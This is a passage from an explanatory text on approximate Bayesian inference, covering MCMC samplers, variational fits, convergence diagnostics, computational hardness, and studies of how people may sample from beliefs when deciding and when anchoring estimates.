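The gradient doesn't involve Z, because Z adds only a constant to the logarithm. A finite step size ε introduces some error, which a Metropolis–Hastings test on each step removes. *An introduction to computational complexity in Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods* (2020) cites results showing that the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns d for Metropolis–Hastings, but only in proportion to d^(1/3) for the Langevin version. With a thousand times as many unknowns, the number of steps grows by a factor of at least 1,000 for Metropolis–Hastings and by a factor of ten for the Langevin version.

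Hamiltonian sampling gives the current point a random push and then follows it like a frictionless ball on a surface whose height is −log h. After many small steps it applies the acceptance test to the end point. The ball keeps going in one direction, so the ridge that took a random walk 10,000 steps takes on the order of 100. Each step needs a gradient, which costs more than evaluating h alone, and the method works only for continuous unknowns. A self-tuning version is the default in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics. (Neuroscientists have proposed circuits that would carry out Gibbs or Langevin sampling.)

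### A fit that treats the unknowns as independent

The most common variational family assumes that the unknowns are independent. For the ridge, the fit is then a pair of separate normal curves with means ν₁ and ν₂ and variances v₁ and v₂. Its divergence from the posterior is smallest when both means are 0, which is correct. Apart from a constant, what remains is

KL = ½ [ v₁/0.19 + v₂/0.19 − log v₁ − log v₂ ]

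Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives 1/0.19 = 1/v₁, so v₁ = 0.19, and v₂ is the same. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) shows more generally that, for a normal posterior, such a fit always gets the means right and never overstates the variance of any single unknown.

The variational fit gives x a variance of 0.19, which is the variance x would have if y were known. Because y is unknown, the fit understates the uncertainty about x. Its 95% interval for x runs from −0.85 to 0.85 instead of −1.96 to 1.96, and contains about 61% of the exact posterior probability.

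More computation doesn't help, because an optimiser that updates one curve at a time sets each variance to 0.19 at the first update and never changes it again. Each sweep moves the means by a factor of 0.81, exactly as the Gibbs chain would without noise.

The sampler's error in the variance does shrink. Since the mean is 0, the program can estimate the variance of x by averaging x². For a standard normal unknown, x² has variance 2, and the squares of draws k sweeps apart have a correlation of (0.81ᵏ)², or 0.656ᵏ. The squared error after N sweeps is therefore about

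(2/N) × (1 + 0.656)/(1 − 0.656) = 9.6/N

The fit's error is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, and its square is 0.656. The sampler's mean squared error, 9.6/N, falls to that level at N = 9.6/0.656, or about 15 sweeps after burn-in. This formula is for long runs, and an exact sum for such a short one gives 12. The sampler is still very inaccurate at that point, and it needs nearly 1,000 sweeps to reach a typical error of 0.1. For the mean, the fit has no error, so the sampler never matches its accuracy.

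| Correlation | Sweeps worth one independent draw (mean) | Variance reported by the fit | Sweeps to match the fit's error in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.19 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 19.5 | 0.10 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 0.02 | 104 |

Correlation slows the sampler and makes the factorised fit less accurate. Both problems disappear if the program works with x and u = y − 0.9x instead of x and y, because x and u are independent. Gibbs sampling then produces independent draws, and the factorised fit is exact. In practice the program has to learn the correlations first, which samplers often do during part of the warm-up period.

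The fit is overconfident about the sum x + y and underconfident about the difference x − y. It gives both a variance of 0.38, but the correct variances are 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference.

Choosing another measure of closeness changes which quantities the fit gets wrong, but doesn't remove the error. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that if a posterior has correlated unknowns, a factorised fit can match at most one of three things: the variances, the precisions (the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix) or the generalised variance, a single measure of overall spread. On the ridge, the usual fit has the right precisions but a generalised variance of 0.036 instead of 0.19. Swapping q and p in the divergence gives the right variances, but then the generalised variance is 1, more than five times too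 large. The swapped divergence also requires averaging over the posterior, which the user couldn't compute. Some newer divergences do worse, because the fitted variances can collapse to zero or grow without limit.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee accurate variances either. Margossian and Saul consider many unknowns with the same correlation between every pair. As the number of unknowns grows, the divergence per unknown goes to zero, yet with a correlation of 0.9 the fitted variances are only a tenth of the true ones. For posteriors that weren't normal, they found that the fit understated the variances on average but not in every case.

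### Two separated peaks

Now suppose the posterior has two equal round peaks, one at (5, 5) and the other at (−5, −5), each with variance 1 in both directions. The exact mean and variance of x are 0 and 26.

A Gibbs chain at the first peak can leave only if it draws a value of one unknown extreme enough that it could plausibly have come from the other peak. The chance of crossing, averaged over the peak, is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ per update. Each sweep updates both unknowns, so the chain crosses about once in 1.1 million sweeps. More than 99.9% of runs of 1,000 sweeps therefore stay at the peak where they began, and give a mean near 5 or −5 and a variance near 1. If the peaks were at 4 and −4, the chain would cross about once in 10,000 sweeps.

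Such a run looks excellent because the two unknowns are independent within one peak, so successive draws have no autocorrelation and the apparent effective sample size is the full 1,000. But the chain has converged only to the part of the posterior it started in, which Geyer calls pseudo-convergence.

The variational fit also settles on one peak. A normal curve that matches one of the two peaks exactly has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69, since it is twice as high there as the posterior. The best curve centred between them has a divergence of about 14.5. The divergence is averaged over the fit, so it penalises probability placed in the empty middle far more than a missing peak. Even a curve fitted to a peak with 10% of the posterior would have a divergence of only 2.3, so an optimiser that starts near a minor peak may stay there. The sampler would eventually cross between peaks, but this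 can take impractically long.

### Methods between sampling and fitting

Lange, Benjamin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolating Between Sampling and Variational Inference with Infinite Stochastic Mixtures*, treat the two families as ends of a scale. Their approximation is an average of many simple distributions, such as small normal curves, with randomly drawn centres and widths. Shrinking each curve to a point gives ordinary sampling. Drawing the same best-fitting curve every time gives variational inference. In between, the program draws the centre and width, together called θ, from

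log ψ(θ) = ½ log |F(θ)| − λ KL(q_θ ‖ p) + constant

The first term favours narrow curves, because their Fisher information F is larger, and the second favours curves that fit the posterior well. The user sets the balance with λ. At λ = 1 the method behaves like sampling, with no bias and high variance. As λ grows, it approaches the single best fit.

They proved that raising λ slightly above 1 always reduces the expected divergence, compared with sampling, for the same number of components. Their proof that the method also beats variational inference requires enough components and a posterior with heavier tails than the fit, and it relies on an unproved conjecture. On three reference problems, the method did as well as or better than both sampling and variational inference on average.

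The best λ depends on how long the program will run. A short run benefits from the lower variance of wide curves, while a long one should end near λ = 1. Lange and colleagues suggest lowering λ during a run, which would give a rough answer early and still remove the bias later. But they measure computation by the number of components, which leaves out the time needed to evaluate the divergence many times for each draw of θ and to make the draws independent. The method also doesn't solve the problem of separated peaks, since the distribution of θ then has separated peaks too.

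More simply, a variational fit can supply the starting point for a chain or the proposal for importance sampling. In importance sampling, the spread of the weights then gives some indication of how good the fit was. Sanborn (2015), in *Types of approximation for probabilistic cognition*, suggested that the brain might sample within regions and use a variational scheme for the messages between them.

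### Convergence checks and their blind spots

The standard check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. R-hat puts a number on this:

R̂ = √[ (N − 1)/N + B/W ]

B is the variance of the chains' averages, and W is the average variance within a chain. If every chain no longer depends on where it started and has run for long enough, B is small and R-hat is close to 1. With two chains on each of the two peaks, B is about 33 and W about 1, so R-hat is 5.9, far enough above 1 to make the problem obvious.

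For a long time, users accepted any R-hat below 1.1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) showed in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* that this was too lenient. They ran four chains of 1,000 draws and gave one of them a third of the variance of the others. The traditional R-hat was well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions, because it compares the chains' averages, which agreed. It also missed a shifted chain when the distribution had infinite variance. Their version replaces the draws with their ranks and also compares the chains' spread. They recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01 and a total effective sample size above 400. On the ridge, reaching that effective sample size takes about 950 sweeps per chain.

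They also advise computing the effective sample size from all the chains together. When the peaks are well separated, the result is close to the number of peaks the chains have found. In the two-peak example it is about 2, whereas computing it from any one chain alone would give 1,000.

All of this depends on at least one chain reaching each peak. If each of four chains is equally likely to start near either peak, all four start near the same one one time in eight, and R-hat is then close to 1. If 5% of starting points lead to the second peak, four chains miss it 81% of the time, even if that peak holds half the posterior probability. When the chains reach both peaks, pooling them doesn't correct the estimate, because the share of chains at each peak depends on where they started, not on the posterior.

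Geyer therefore thinks that comparing many short runs can be worse than useless, because it gives confidence in results that may be completely wrong. He recommends at least one overnight run and describes samplers that seemed to have converged until, after weeks, they found a new region and the results changed radically. With enough computing time, both recommendations can be followed by running several long chains. Using several chains can reveal disagreements that a single chain can't show, and longer chains are more likely to cross between regions, though neither guarantees correct results.

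Later work has improved the checks but has not closed this gap. In *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022) compute R-hat separately for different quantiles. This catches some failures that other versions miss, but they call the general problem "essentially unsolved". Margossian's 2026 notes list the right threshold for R-hat, and R-hat's exact relation to the bias of an unfinished chain, as open research questions.

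Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) also proved, in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, that it is computationally hard to tell whether a chain is close to its final distribution by a given time or still far from it at some multiple of that time. This holds even for chains known to converge quickly. No fast check can therefore be reliable for every chain, unless a large class of problems is much easier than most computer scientists believe.

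### Hardness in the worst case and structure in practice

Cooper's result was about exact inference, but Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* gives one form of their result, that it is NP-hard to estimate a posterior probability in a belief network with an absolute error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, so even a slight improvement on that answer is hard to guarantee in the worst case.

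Sampling offers no way round this. If a program could draw quickly from every such posterior, a few hundred draws would usually give any probability to within 0.05, which would contradict the theorem unless the hard problems were easy after all. The square-root law remains true, but it counts draws, and each effectively independent draw may take exponentially long to produce. (The relation doesn't hold in reverse. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, there are distributions a program can sample quickly but whose probabilities it cannot compute quickly.)

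In a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij used such proofs against a common defence of Bayesian models of the mind. Critics had said the calculations were too hard for a brain, and modellers had replied that the brain only approximates them. Kwisthout and his colleagues answered that approximation alone doesn't make an intractable problem tractable.

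The best reply is that real problems are not the arbitrary networks that the theorems cover. Dagum and Luby (1997) specify in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Many networks also have mostly local connections. In the ridge example, one change of variables removed the difficulty.

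Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, accept this reply but want modellers to say which structure they rely on and to prove that it is enough. In their example, someone looks for the explanation that is best under the largest number of settings of some unobserved background variables. A sampler picks settings at random, finds the best explanation for each, and chooses the one that is best most often.

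Each of these searches takes time proportional to cᵗn, where n is the number of variables, c is the number of values each can take, and t is the treewidth, which is low when connections are mostly local. With 1,000 two-valued variables, cᵗn is 32,000 for a treewidth of 5 and about 10^18 for a treewidth of 50. The number of searches needed depends on how often different settings lead to different best explanations. If they rarely do, a few are enough, but if the leading explanations are almost tied, the number can grow exponentially.

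So the method is fast when c and t are small and the winner is clear. Kwisthout and van Rooij argue that human beliefs may well have low treewidth, because low treewidth protects a learner from reading too much into limited data, and people seem to have some protection of this kind. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that the winner is clear, but they knew of no study that had measured this in people.

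## Choosing between two options on the strength of a few samples

If human beliefs have enough structure for a brain to sample from them, a person has to decide how many samples to take before acting. In many experiments people seem to take one or two, far fewer than a statistician would accept. In *One and Done?*, Vul and colleagues argue that this can be the best policy when time is limited.

### Bayesian crowds, erratic individuals

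Their puzzle comes from two sets of data. In one, more than 100 people learned to sort items into two categories, A and B, and then classified seven test items. A Bayesian model averaged over every logical rule for sorting, weighting each by its posterior probability. It predicted almost perfectly what share of people would put each item in A, but predicted individuals' sets of answers poorly, even with an allowance for random slips. Both can happen when, for example, two equally probable rules disagree about all seven items. Someone who averages over the rules is undecided on every item and should give a mixture of answers, while someone who has picked one rule will follow it throughout. The participants each seemed to have picked one or a few rules, and each rule turned up with a frequency close to its posterior probability.

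The other data come from a 2006 study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, who asked people to predict everyday quantities, such as the baking time of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the posterior median, but individual answers varied about as widely as the posterior, though somewhat less for human life spans. If everyone had worked out the posterior median, their answers would have clustered around it.

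Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, concluded from the same study that a group of people can look well informed even if no member knows much. Their simulated person remembers two cases, discards any below the current value, and reports the smaller of those that remain. If a cake has been baking for between 30 and 60 minutes, and she remembers cakes that took 30 and 60, she answers 60. If both cases are below the current value, she adds 30% to it. This model matched the median answers better than the full Bayesian model in six of eight domains. It did badly on life spans, because it predicts that a 96-year-old will reach nearly 125. Mozer and his colleagues would have accepted 20 samples per person as a version of the Bayesian account, but they thought that an account with two had to "be viewed as qualitatively distinct".

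The disagreement is partly about what people know. Mozer's simulated person may know of only two cakes, whereas *One and Done?* assumes that people know the whole distribution and draw a few samples from it. Vul and colleagues cite some indirect evidence that people know the whole distribution. When someone guesses the same quantity twice, the guesses differ more if more time has passed between them or if the person has a smaller working memory. Someone who knew only two cases would have to use the same two for the second guess, however long she waited. The pattern makes more sense if people reuse recent samples until they forget them.

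### Accuracy with k samples

Vul and colleagues consider an agent who draws k samples from the posterior and chooses the option that comes up most often. In the dark bedroom, where the edge is the switch with probability 0.80, an agent who draws one sample bets on the switch 80% of the time. She is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.80 if she always bet on the switch. With five samples, she is right with probability 0.765.

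Most decisions are more or less lopsided than this one. Suppose the agent can't tell in advance how lopsided, so that p, the probability that the first option is right, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Then every count j of samples favouring that option, from 0 to k, is also equally likely. Given the count, the average value of p is (j + 1)/(k + 2), just as seven heads in ten tosses gave a mean bias of 8/12. For odd k, a majority means a count between (k + 1)/2 and k, and the average of those counts is (3k + 1)/4. The agent's average accuracy is therefore

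[(3k + 1)/4 + 1] / (k + 2) = (3k + 5) / [4(k + 2)]

An agent with the exact posterior always takes the more probable option and is right 75% of the time on average. An agent that relies on k samples instead falls short of that accuracy by 1/[4(k + 2)].

| Samples | Average accuracy | Shortfall | Typical error in estimating p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.24 |
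| 5 | 0.714 | 0.036 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.722 | 0.028 | 0.15 |
| 99 | 0.748 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Random guessing is right half the time, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement. Taking an even number of samples is never worthwhile, because an agent who breaks ties at random does no better with two samples than with one.

The error in the estimate of p falls as 1/√k, as for any Monte Carlo estimate, but the shortfall in accuracy falls roughly as 1/k. The agent mostly picks the wrong option when p is within about 1/√k of one half, which happens with a probability of about 1/√k. The two options are then nearly equally good, so picking the wrong one lowers expected accuracy by only about 1/√k. Multiplying this loss by the probability of a close case gives a shortfall of about 1/k.

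This is an average over easy and hard decisions. At the least favourable p, the shortfall is 0.125 with one sample, 0.087 with three and 0.071 with five, and it then falls only in proportion to 1/√k. So an agent who expects probabilities near 0.7 should take more samples than the average implies, and one who expects near-certainties or near-ties should take fewer.

### Paying for samples with time

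Now suppose that acting takes as long as drawing R samples, that the agent faces one decision after another, and that she gains a point when she is right and loses one when she is wrong. With accuracy a, a decision earns 2a − 1 points on average, which works out at (k + 1)/[2(k + 2)]. It takes R + k units of time, so her rate of earning is

(k + 1) / [2(k + 2)(R + k)]

| Samples | Points per 1,000 units of time, R = 8 | Points per 1,000 units of time, R = 50 |
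|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 29.6 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 26.7 | 7.7 |

One sample is best at R = 8. At R = 50 seven samples are narrowly best, and even three do only about 3% worse. Comparing k samples with k + 2 shows that the extra two are worth taking only when R is above (k + 2)². One sample is therefore best up to R = 9, three up to 25, five up to 49 and seven up to 81. Someone who becomes a hundred times faster at sampling should take only about ten times as many samples.

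Vul and colleagues put the limit for one sample at a ratio of 10, close to the formula's 9. They also consider an agent who loses nothing by being wrong. If a sample takes as long as an action, she has time for 100 random guesses or 50 decisions with one sample each. The guesses earn 50 points on average, which is the most the decisions could earn if every one were right. Vul and colleagues report that such an agent should take no samples at ratios below 2. The formula gives 3, a small difference that may come from their testing a limited set of ratios.

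The size of R in practice is uncertain. They speculate that it is about 10 for a typical experiment, since a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds.

Fixing the number of samples in advance is wasteful, because if the first three of five planned samples agree, the other two can't change the decision. A better rule is to stop when one option is a set number of samples ahead. With a lead of two, the agent takes π (about 3.14) samples on average and is right 71.5% of the time, slightly more often than with a fixed five. Vul and colleagues found that when samples take little time, rules of this kind earn somewhat more but use about the same number of samples. With no penalty for errors, the best average number stays at zero or one for ratios below 25, whichever rule the agent uses.

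More options call for more samples. With up to 32 options, one sample is still best over a wide range of costs, but the best number rises faster as samples get cheaper, and it reached 75 in their calculations. For a given cost, it grows with the logarithm of the number of options, while accuracy falls. People's response times follow the same logarithmic pattern, known as the Hick–Hyman law, and their accuracy also falls if nobody tells them to keep it up. (A majority vote over a language model's answers relies on similar arithmetic.)

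For continuous choices, such as where to aim, the best number of samples depends on how wide the target is compared with the agent's uncertainty. Careful aim won't help someone throw paper into a bin from the top of the Empire State Building, and she doesn't need it if the bin is an inch below her hand. Many samples are worthwhile only between those extremes, and only if they are quick to draw.

All this assumes that all right answers are equally valuable and all wrong ones equally bad. In Russian roulette, one sample misses the loaded chamber five times in six, and five samples miss it 40% of the time. Vul and colleagues suggest that people might deliberately oversample outcomes with extreme consequences, much as importance sampling does for rare events.

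### Whether it is rational to match the posterior

Someone who decides from one sample chooses each option in proportion to its probability, which psychologists call probability matching. Eberhardt and Danks (2011), in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, object to treating this as evidence that people are rational Bayesians. If three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, every rational person with that posterior who wants to be right should choose the third. Yet researchers count it as a success for the Bayesian model when 30%, 30% and 40% of participants choose the three hypotheses. Matching is also less accurate than always choosing the most probable option, as in the bets on the switch.

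They also find it odd that people manage the hard part, updating on the evidence, and then fail at the easy part, picking the hypothesis with the highest probability. Sampling offers a good explanation, because an agent who has drawn one hypothesis from the posterior has no list of probabilities to compare. She would have to draw more samples to find out which hypothesis is most probable, and that takes time.

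But the answer depends on the calculation's assumption that every second saved goes towards another decision of equal value. Participants in the baking study answered only a handful of questions and had no more waiting. A defender could say that they brought a habit from everyday life, where more decisions are waiting. Eberhardt and Danks discuss a general version of this defence and object that it doesn't specify which everyday task the habit suits or explain why people would apply it in the laboratory. That seems fair. *One and Done?* shows that a single sample is best under some conditions, but researchers still have to show that those conditions hold where they observe matching.

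Other defences of matching are weaker. One relies on competition for food, but as Eberhardt and Danks point out, one participant's correct answer doesn't stop others from answering correctly too. In the competitive case, two animals look for food that is in one place with probability 0.75 and in another with probability 0.25, and neither gets any if both choose the same place. Matching is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither animal can gain by changing strategy alone.

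A crowd can also match the posterior without any of its members doing so. If people's beliefs or preferences differ slightly and everyone picks their own favourite, the group's choices will spread across the options. This explanation would preserve the ordinary idea of rationality, but nobody had shown that the differences between people would produce a match. Collecting repeated choices from each person would test it. *Fast and Accurate Learning When Making Discrete Numerical Estimates* fits each participant separately and reports that very few gave the maximum or mean of the posterior, and that the large majority seemed to draw one or more samples.

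### When exact computation costs less than a sample

Vul and colleagues assume that each sample is an independent, unbiased draw from the posterior, but they concede that one draw may take many steps of a Markov chain. The time needed for an unbiased draw is central to the explanation of anchoring. If each sample takes longer, R falls, which strengthens the case for taking few samples within their framework. It may also mean that the agent shouldn't sample at all.

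Davis's *Rational representations of uncertainty* illustrates this point with an observer who watches a shopper in a mall and predicts his next step. Her model might give the shopper several sub-goals, such as items on a list, and an exact prediction would then have to consider every combination of them. With rejection sampling, a simple way to get an unbiased draw, she would simulate random shoppers until one took exactly the steps she has seen, then use that shopper's next step as her draw.

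Six sub-goals that can each take ten values have a million possible combinations. If the observed steps had a probability of one in a thousand, rejection sampling would need about a thousand simulated shoppers to produce one sample, which is much less computation than the exact answer requires. If the shopper took an odd route with a probability of one in ten million, one sample would need about ten million simulated shoppers, and exact inference would take less computation. The computation needed for exact inference grows exponentially with the number of sub-goals, while that needed for sampling grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the evidence.

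She might instead have memorised which step usually follows each sequence of steps, so that looking up the answer takes a single operation. In the earlier calculation with R = 8, an exact answer beats a single sample if it takes less time than drawing about 5.5 samples. A lookup that takes no longer than one sample beats it if the lookup is right more than two-thirds of the time.

However, a memorised table needs an entry for every sequence of steps, takes a lot of data to learn and is useless in a different mall. Knowing what the shopper likes to eat also helps predict what he will do in an airport. Davis therefore argues for pluralism, in which a theory of efficient thinking should choose the representation and the algorithm together, considering memory, learning and the range of tasks ahead. He doesn't claim to have measured which combination people use. Still, his argument limits what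 *One and Done?* can establish, because its proof that one sample beats many doesn't show whether one sample beats a good table.

People's samples may also be biased and dependent on one another. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* reports both problems in the outcomes people generate when facing risky choices.

### Do people sample more when it matters?

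If people choose their number of samples sensibly, they should take more when the stakes are higher. Vul and colleagues looked for this in 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly chose between options with different chances of paying off. If one lever pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, someone who decides on one sample pulls the better lever 70% of the time, while someone who keeps sampling until one lever leads by two pulls it 84% of the time. Vul and colleagues worked backwards from people's choices to estimate an effective number of samples for each study. Across the studies, this number rose with the amount people stood to gain by always choosing the better option, with a correlation of 0.61 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.81).

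This is suggestive, but the studies differed in many other ways. Choices alone also can't show that people were sampling, because waiting for a lead of two produces the same choice probabilities as squaring the two posterior probabilities, rescaling them and drawing once. Response times can help distinguish the two methods, because waiting for a lead takes longer when the samples disagree. It takes two draws if the outcome is certain and an average of four if it is a toss-up.

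Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015) tested this prediction in *Think again?*. They showed 320 people a ball moving inside a box, hid the ball, and asked whether it would go through a hole. People took longest when the group was most divided about the answer. The paper's model assumes that people run noisy mental simulations until one answer is ahead by a set number, and a lead of two fit the data best.

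The evidence for a lead of two over a single simulation is mixed. A model with a single simulation fitted people's answers slightly better (a correlation of 0.80, against 0.77) and their overall response times about as well. Much of the variation in response times came from bounces, which any model that simulates them can explain. People took about 0.8 seconds when the ball didn't bounce and 1.25 seconds when it bounced twice. But among trials with the same number of bounces, the single-simulation model explained almost none of the variation in response times, while the model with a lead of two had correlations between 0.18 and 0.45.

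The fitted times also allow a rough check on whether a lead of two was sensible. One simulation took about 46 milliseconds, plus 64 milliseconds for each bounce, and the rest of a trial took about three seconds, so R was between about 17 and 64. If p is uniformly distributed, a lead of two is best when R is between about 6 and 31 if errors lose points, and between about 29 and 112 if they don't. A lead of two was therefore about right, though p was probably not uniformly distributed in the experiment.

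More recent studies also found that people slow down when they are unsure. In *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability*, 23 people combined stated priors and likelihoods inside a brain scanner, and they responded more slowly the closer their reported probability was to 0.5. But many theories of decision-making predict this. *Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* found that people uncovered more dots before choosing between two patches when the choice was harder. Those samples came from the screen, so the result shows that people adjust how much evidence they gather. They may or may not adjust how long they think in the same way.

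Another approach estimates the number of samples from the spread of people's answers, since averages of fewer draws vary more. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes such a method for probability judgements. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) applied the idea to judgements of how fair unfamiliar games were and found that imagining a few games, each only a short way ahead, could explain the spread. Hamrick and colleagues cite a similar estimate of three to seven simulations for judgements about towers of blocks. But differences in what people believe also add to the spread, so estimates that compare people with one another may be too low.

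The largest test of stakes is less encouraging for the theory. *Cognitive Biases* describes experiments with 1,236 students in Nairobi, in which the highest payments were a hundred times the usual laboratory rate and exceeded a month's income. The students spent 40% longer on their answers, but their performance improved little if at all. The problems were standard ones that produce systematic errors, such as neglecting base rates. If those errors came from drawing too few samples from the right posterior, the extra time should have reduced them. Extra time would help much less if the students were sampling from the wrong distribution, or if their samples still depended on where they started.

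## Numerical estimates that stay close to their starting point

Most people don't know how long Mars takes to orbit the Sun. Many estimate it by starting from Earth's 365 days and adjusting upwards, because they know Mars is further from the Sun. They tend to stop well short of the correct answer, 687 days. Psychologists call this bias towards the starting value anchoring.

The starting value, or anchor, can also come from someone else. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018) describes the classic experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below the number it landed on. People who had seen a high number then estimated a higher percentage, although the number was obviously unrelated to it.

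Anchoring may be less irrational than it looks. A Markov chain that stops during burn-in behaves the same way, because its position still depends on where it started.

### The guess as an unfinished chain

In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) treat a person's first guess as the start of a Metropolis–Hastings chain. At each step, she considers a random adjustment and accepts or rejects it by comparing the posterior probabilities of the current and adjusted values. Her answer is the value she has reached when she stops.

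The bias after i steps is the gap between the chain's average position, over many runs, and the posterior mean. Under mild conditions it obeys

bias ≤ M rⁱ

where M depends mainly on how far away the chain starts, and r, a number below 1, on how quickly it forgets its start. The extra error from using the chain instead of a perfect sample has a bound of the same form.

Suppose someone's beliefs about the length of Mars's year are centred on 687 days, but her estimate starts at 365, which is 322 days too low, and each step leaves 80% of the bias. The bias is then 106 days after five steps, 35 after ten and 4 after twenty. The first step removes 64 days of bias, and the tenth removes 9.

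If each step costs as much as c days of error, she should minimise M rⁱ + ci. Setting the derivative to zero gives

i = ln[M ln(1/r) / c] / ln(1/r)

remaining bias = c / ln(1/r)

| Cost of a step, in days of error | Best number of steps | Remaining bias, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 22 |
| 10 | 9 | 43 |
| 20 | 6 | 84 |

Halving the penalty for each step adds about three steps and halves the remaining bias. If the chain moves more slowly, the best policy leaves more bias. With a penalty of 10 days per step and r = 0.9, it leaves about 95 days of bias. With r = 0.97, the first step isn't worth taking, because it would remove less than 10 days.

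The second formula does not contain M, so someone who knew how far her starting point was from the answer would end with the same bias at any distance, but knowing that distance would mean knowing the answer. If she instead takes the same number of steps wherever she starts, the bias grows in proportion to the distance.

Lieder and colleagues simulated chains that started one to five prior standard deviations from the posterior mean. Across a wide range of trade-offs between time and accuracy, the best number of steps was about ten or fewer. Statisticians often run chains for thousands of steps and would discard these first few as burn-in. Even more bias was acceptable for yes-or-no predictions, because an error in a probability matters little unless it moves the estimate across 50%.

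### Six estimates and one free parameter

The first test used data that Epley and Gilovich published in 2006. They asked 54 people to estimate six quantities, including the length of Mars's year and the freezing point of vodka, for which the natural anchor is water's 32°F. Another group gave a range of plausible values for each quantity. Each average estimate's score was its position in that range, with 0 at the end nearest the anchor and 0.5 in the middle. Five of the six scores were below 0.5.

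Lieder and colleagues fitted one number, the penalty for a step relative to the penalty for an error, to all six averages. The model's scores correlated at about 0.95 with people's, and it correctly predicted which quantity would not show the bias.

The fit is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. With six points, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.60 to 0.99. The paper acknowledges that a proper test of the fit was impossible because Epley and Gilovich hadn't published standard errors.

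The model also assumes that people's beliefs are centred on the true value, with a spread taken from the other group's ranges. If the true value lies on the anchor's side of the middle of the range, the model predicts a score below 0.5 even if the chain runs forever. Some of the correlation may therefore come from where the true values lie within the ranges.

The assumed adjustments are also odd, because they had a standard deviation of 10 for every quantity, whether the unit was days or degrees. Such a chain can move towards the answer by at most four days per step on average, so ten steps from 365 would bring it to about 405 at most, and reaching 687 would take at least 80 steps. The good fit therefore doesn't show that people take about ten steps, an estimate that came from the separate simulations.

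A second data set compared people who had to remember an eight-letter string while estimating with people who didn't. The fitted penalty for each step was higher with this mental load (0.31) than without it (0.18), as the model predicts. But when Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated Epley and Gilovich's work in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, they found anchoring but no reliable effect of mental load on its size.

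### Putting a price on time and error

A better test varies the penalties for time and error directly and controls what people know. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict when a man would get on a bus. Participants saw the timetable, ten earlier departures and the time he reached the stop. Each participant did four versions of the task, which combined a penalty of 0 or 30 points per second of thinking with a penalty of 0 or 10 points per unit of error. A perfect trial earned 100 points, worth one cent.

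The first experiment, with 24 people after exclusions, let them choose their own starting points. The second, with 43, first asked whether the man would leave before or after a suggested time. The analysis fitted a straight line to the predictions:

prediction = α + β × actual departure time

It interpreted α/(1 − β) as people's starting point, and β as how far they moved from it towards the actual time, as a fraction of the full distance.

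| Starting point | Cost of time | Distance covered, errors free | Distance covered, errors costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | None | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Their own | High | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Suggested | None | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Suggested | High | 24.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people moved their estimates less far from the starting point when taking time was heavily penalized, and farther when errors were heavily penalized. This matches the prediction. Because people had the same information in all four versions, it is also good evidence that they adjust how much they think in response to these penalties.

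It is less clear that they were adjusting from an anchor. The program drew each actual departure time at random from those still possible after the man's arrival, so nobody could have predicted it exactly. The best forecaster would predict the average of those times, which is too late for early departures and too early for late ones. Her β would be the share of the variation in departure times that the available information explains, which is below 1. The analysis would therefore show "insufficient adjustment" even though she had no anchor and did not cut her computation short.

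The second experiment partly answers this, because the suggested times did shift people's predictions, which averaged 10.0 minutes after the low suggestion and 12.1 after the high one. But the fitted starting points were only 3 minutes apart (9.7 and 12.7), while the two suggestions in the example timetable were 20 minutes apart. If people had started their chains at the suggested times, the fitted values should have been much further apart. Lieder and colleagues also note that people may take a suggestion as a hint about the answer. The suggestion would then be evidence that changes the posterior itself, and further computation would not undo that change.

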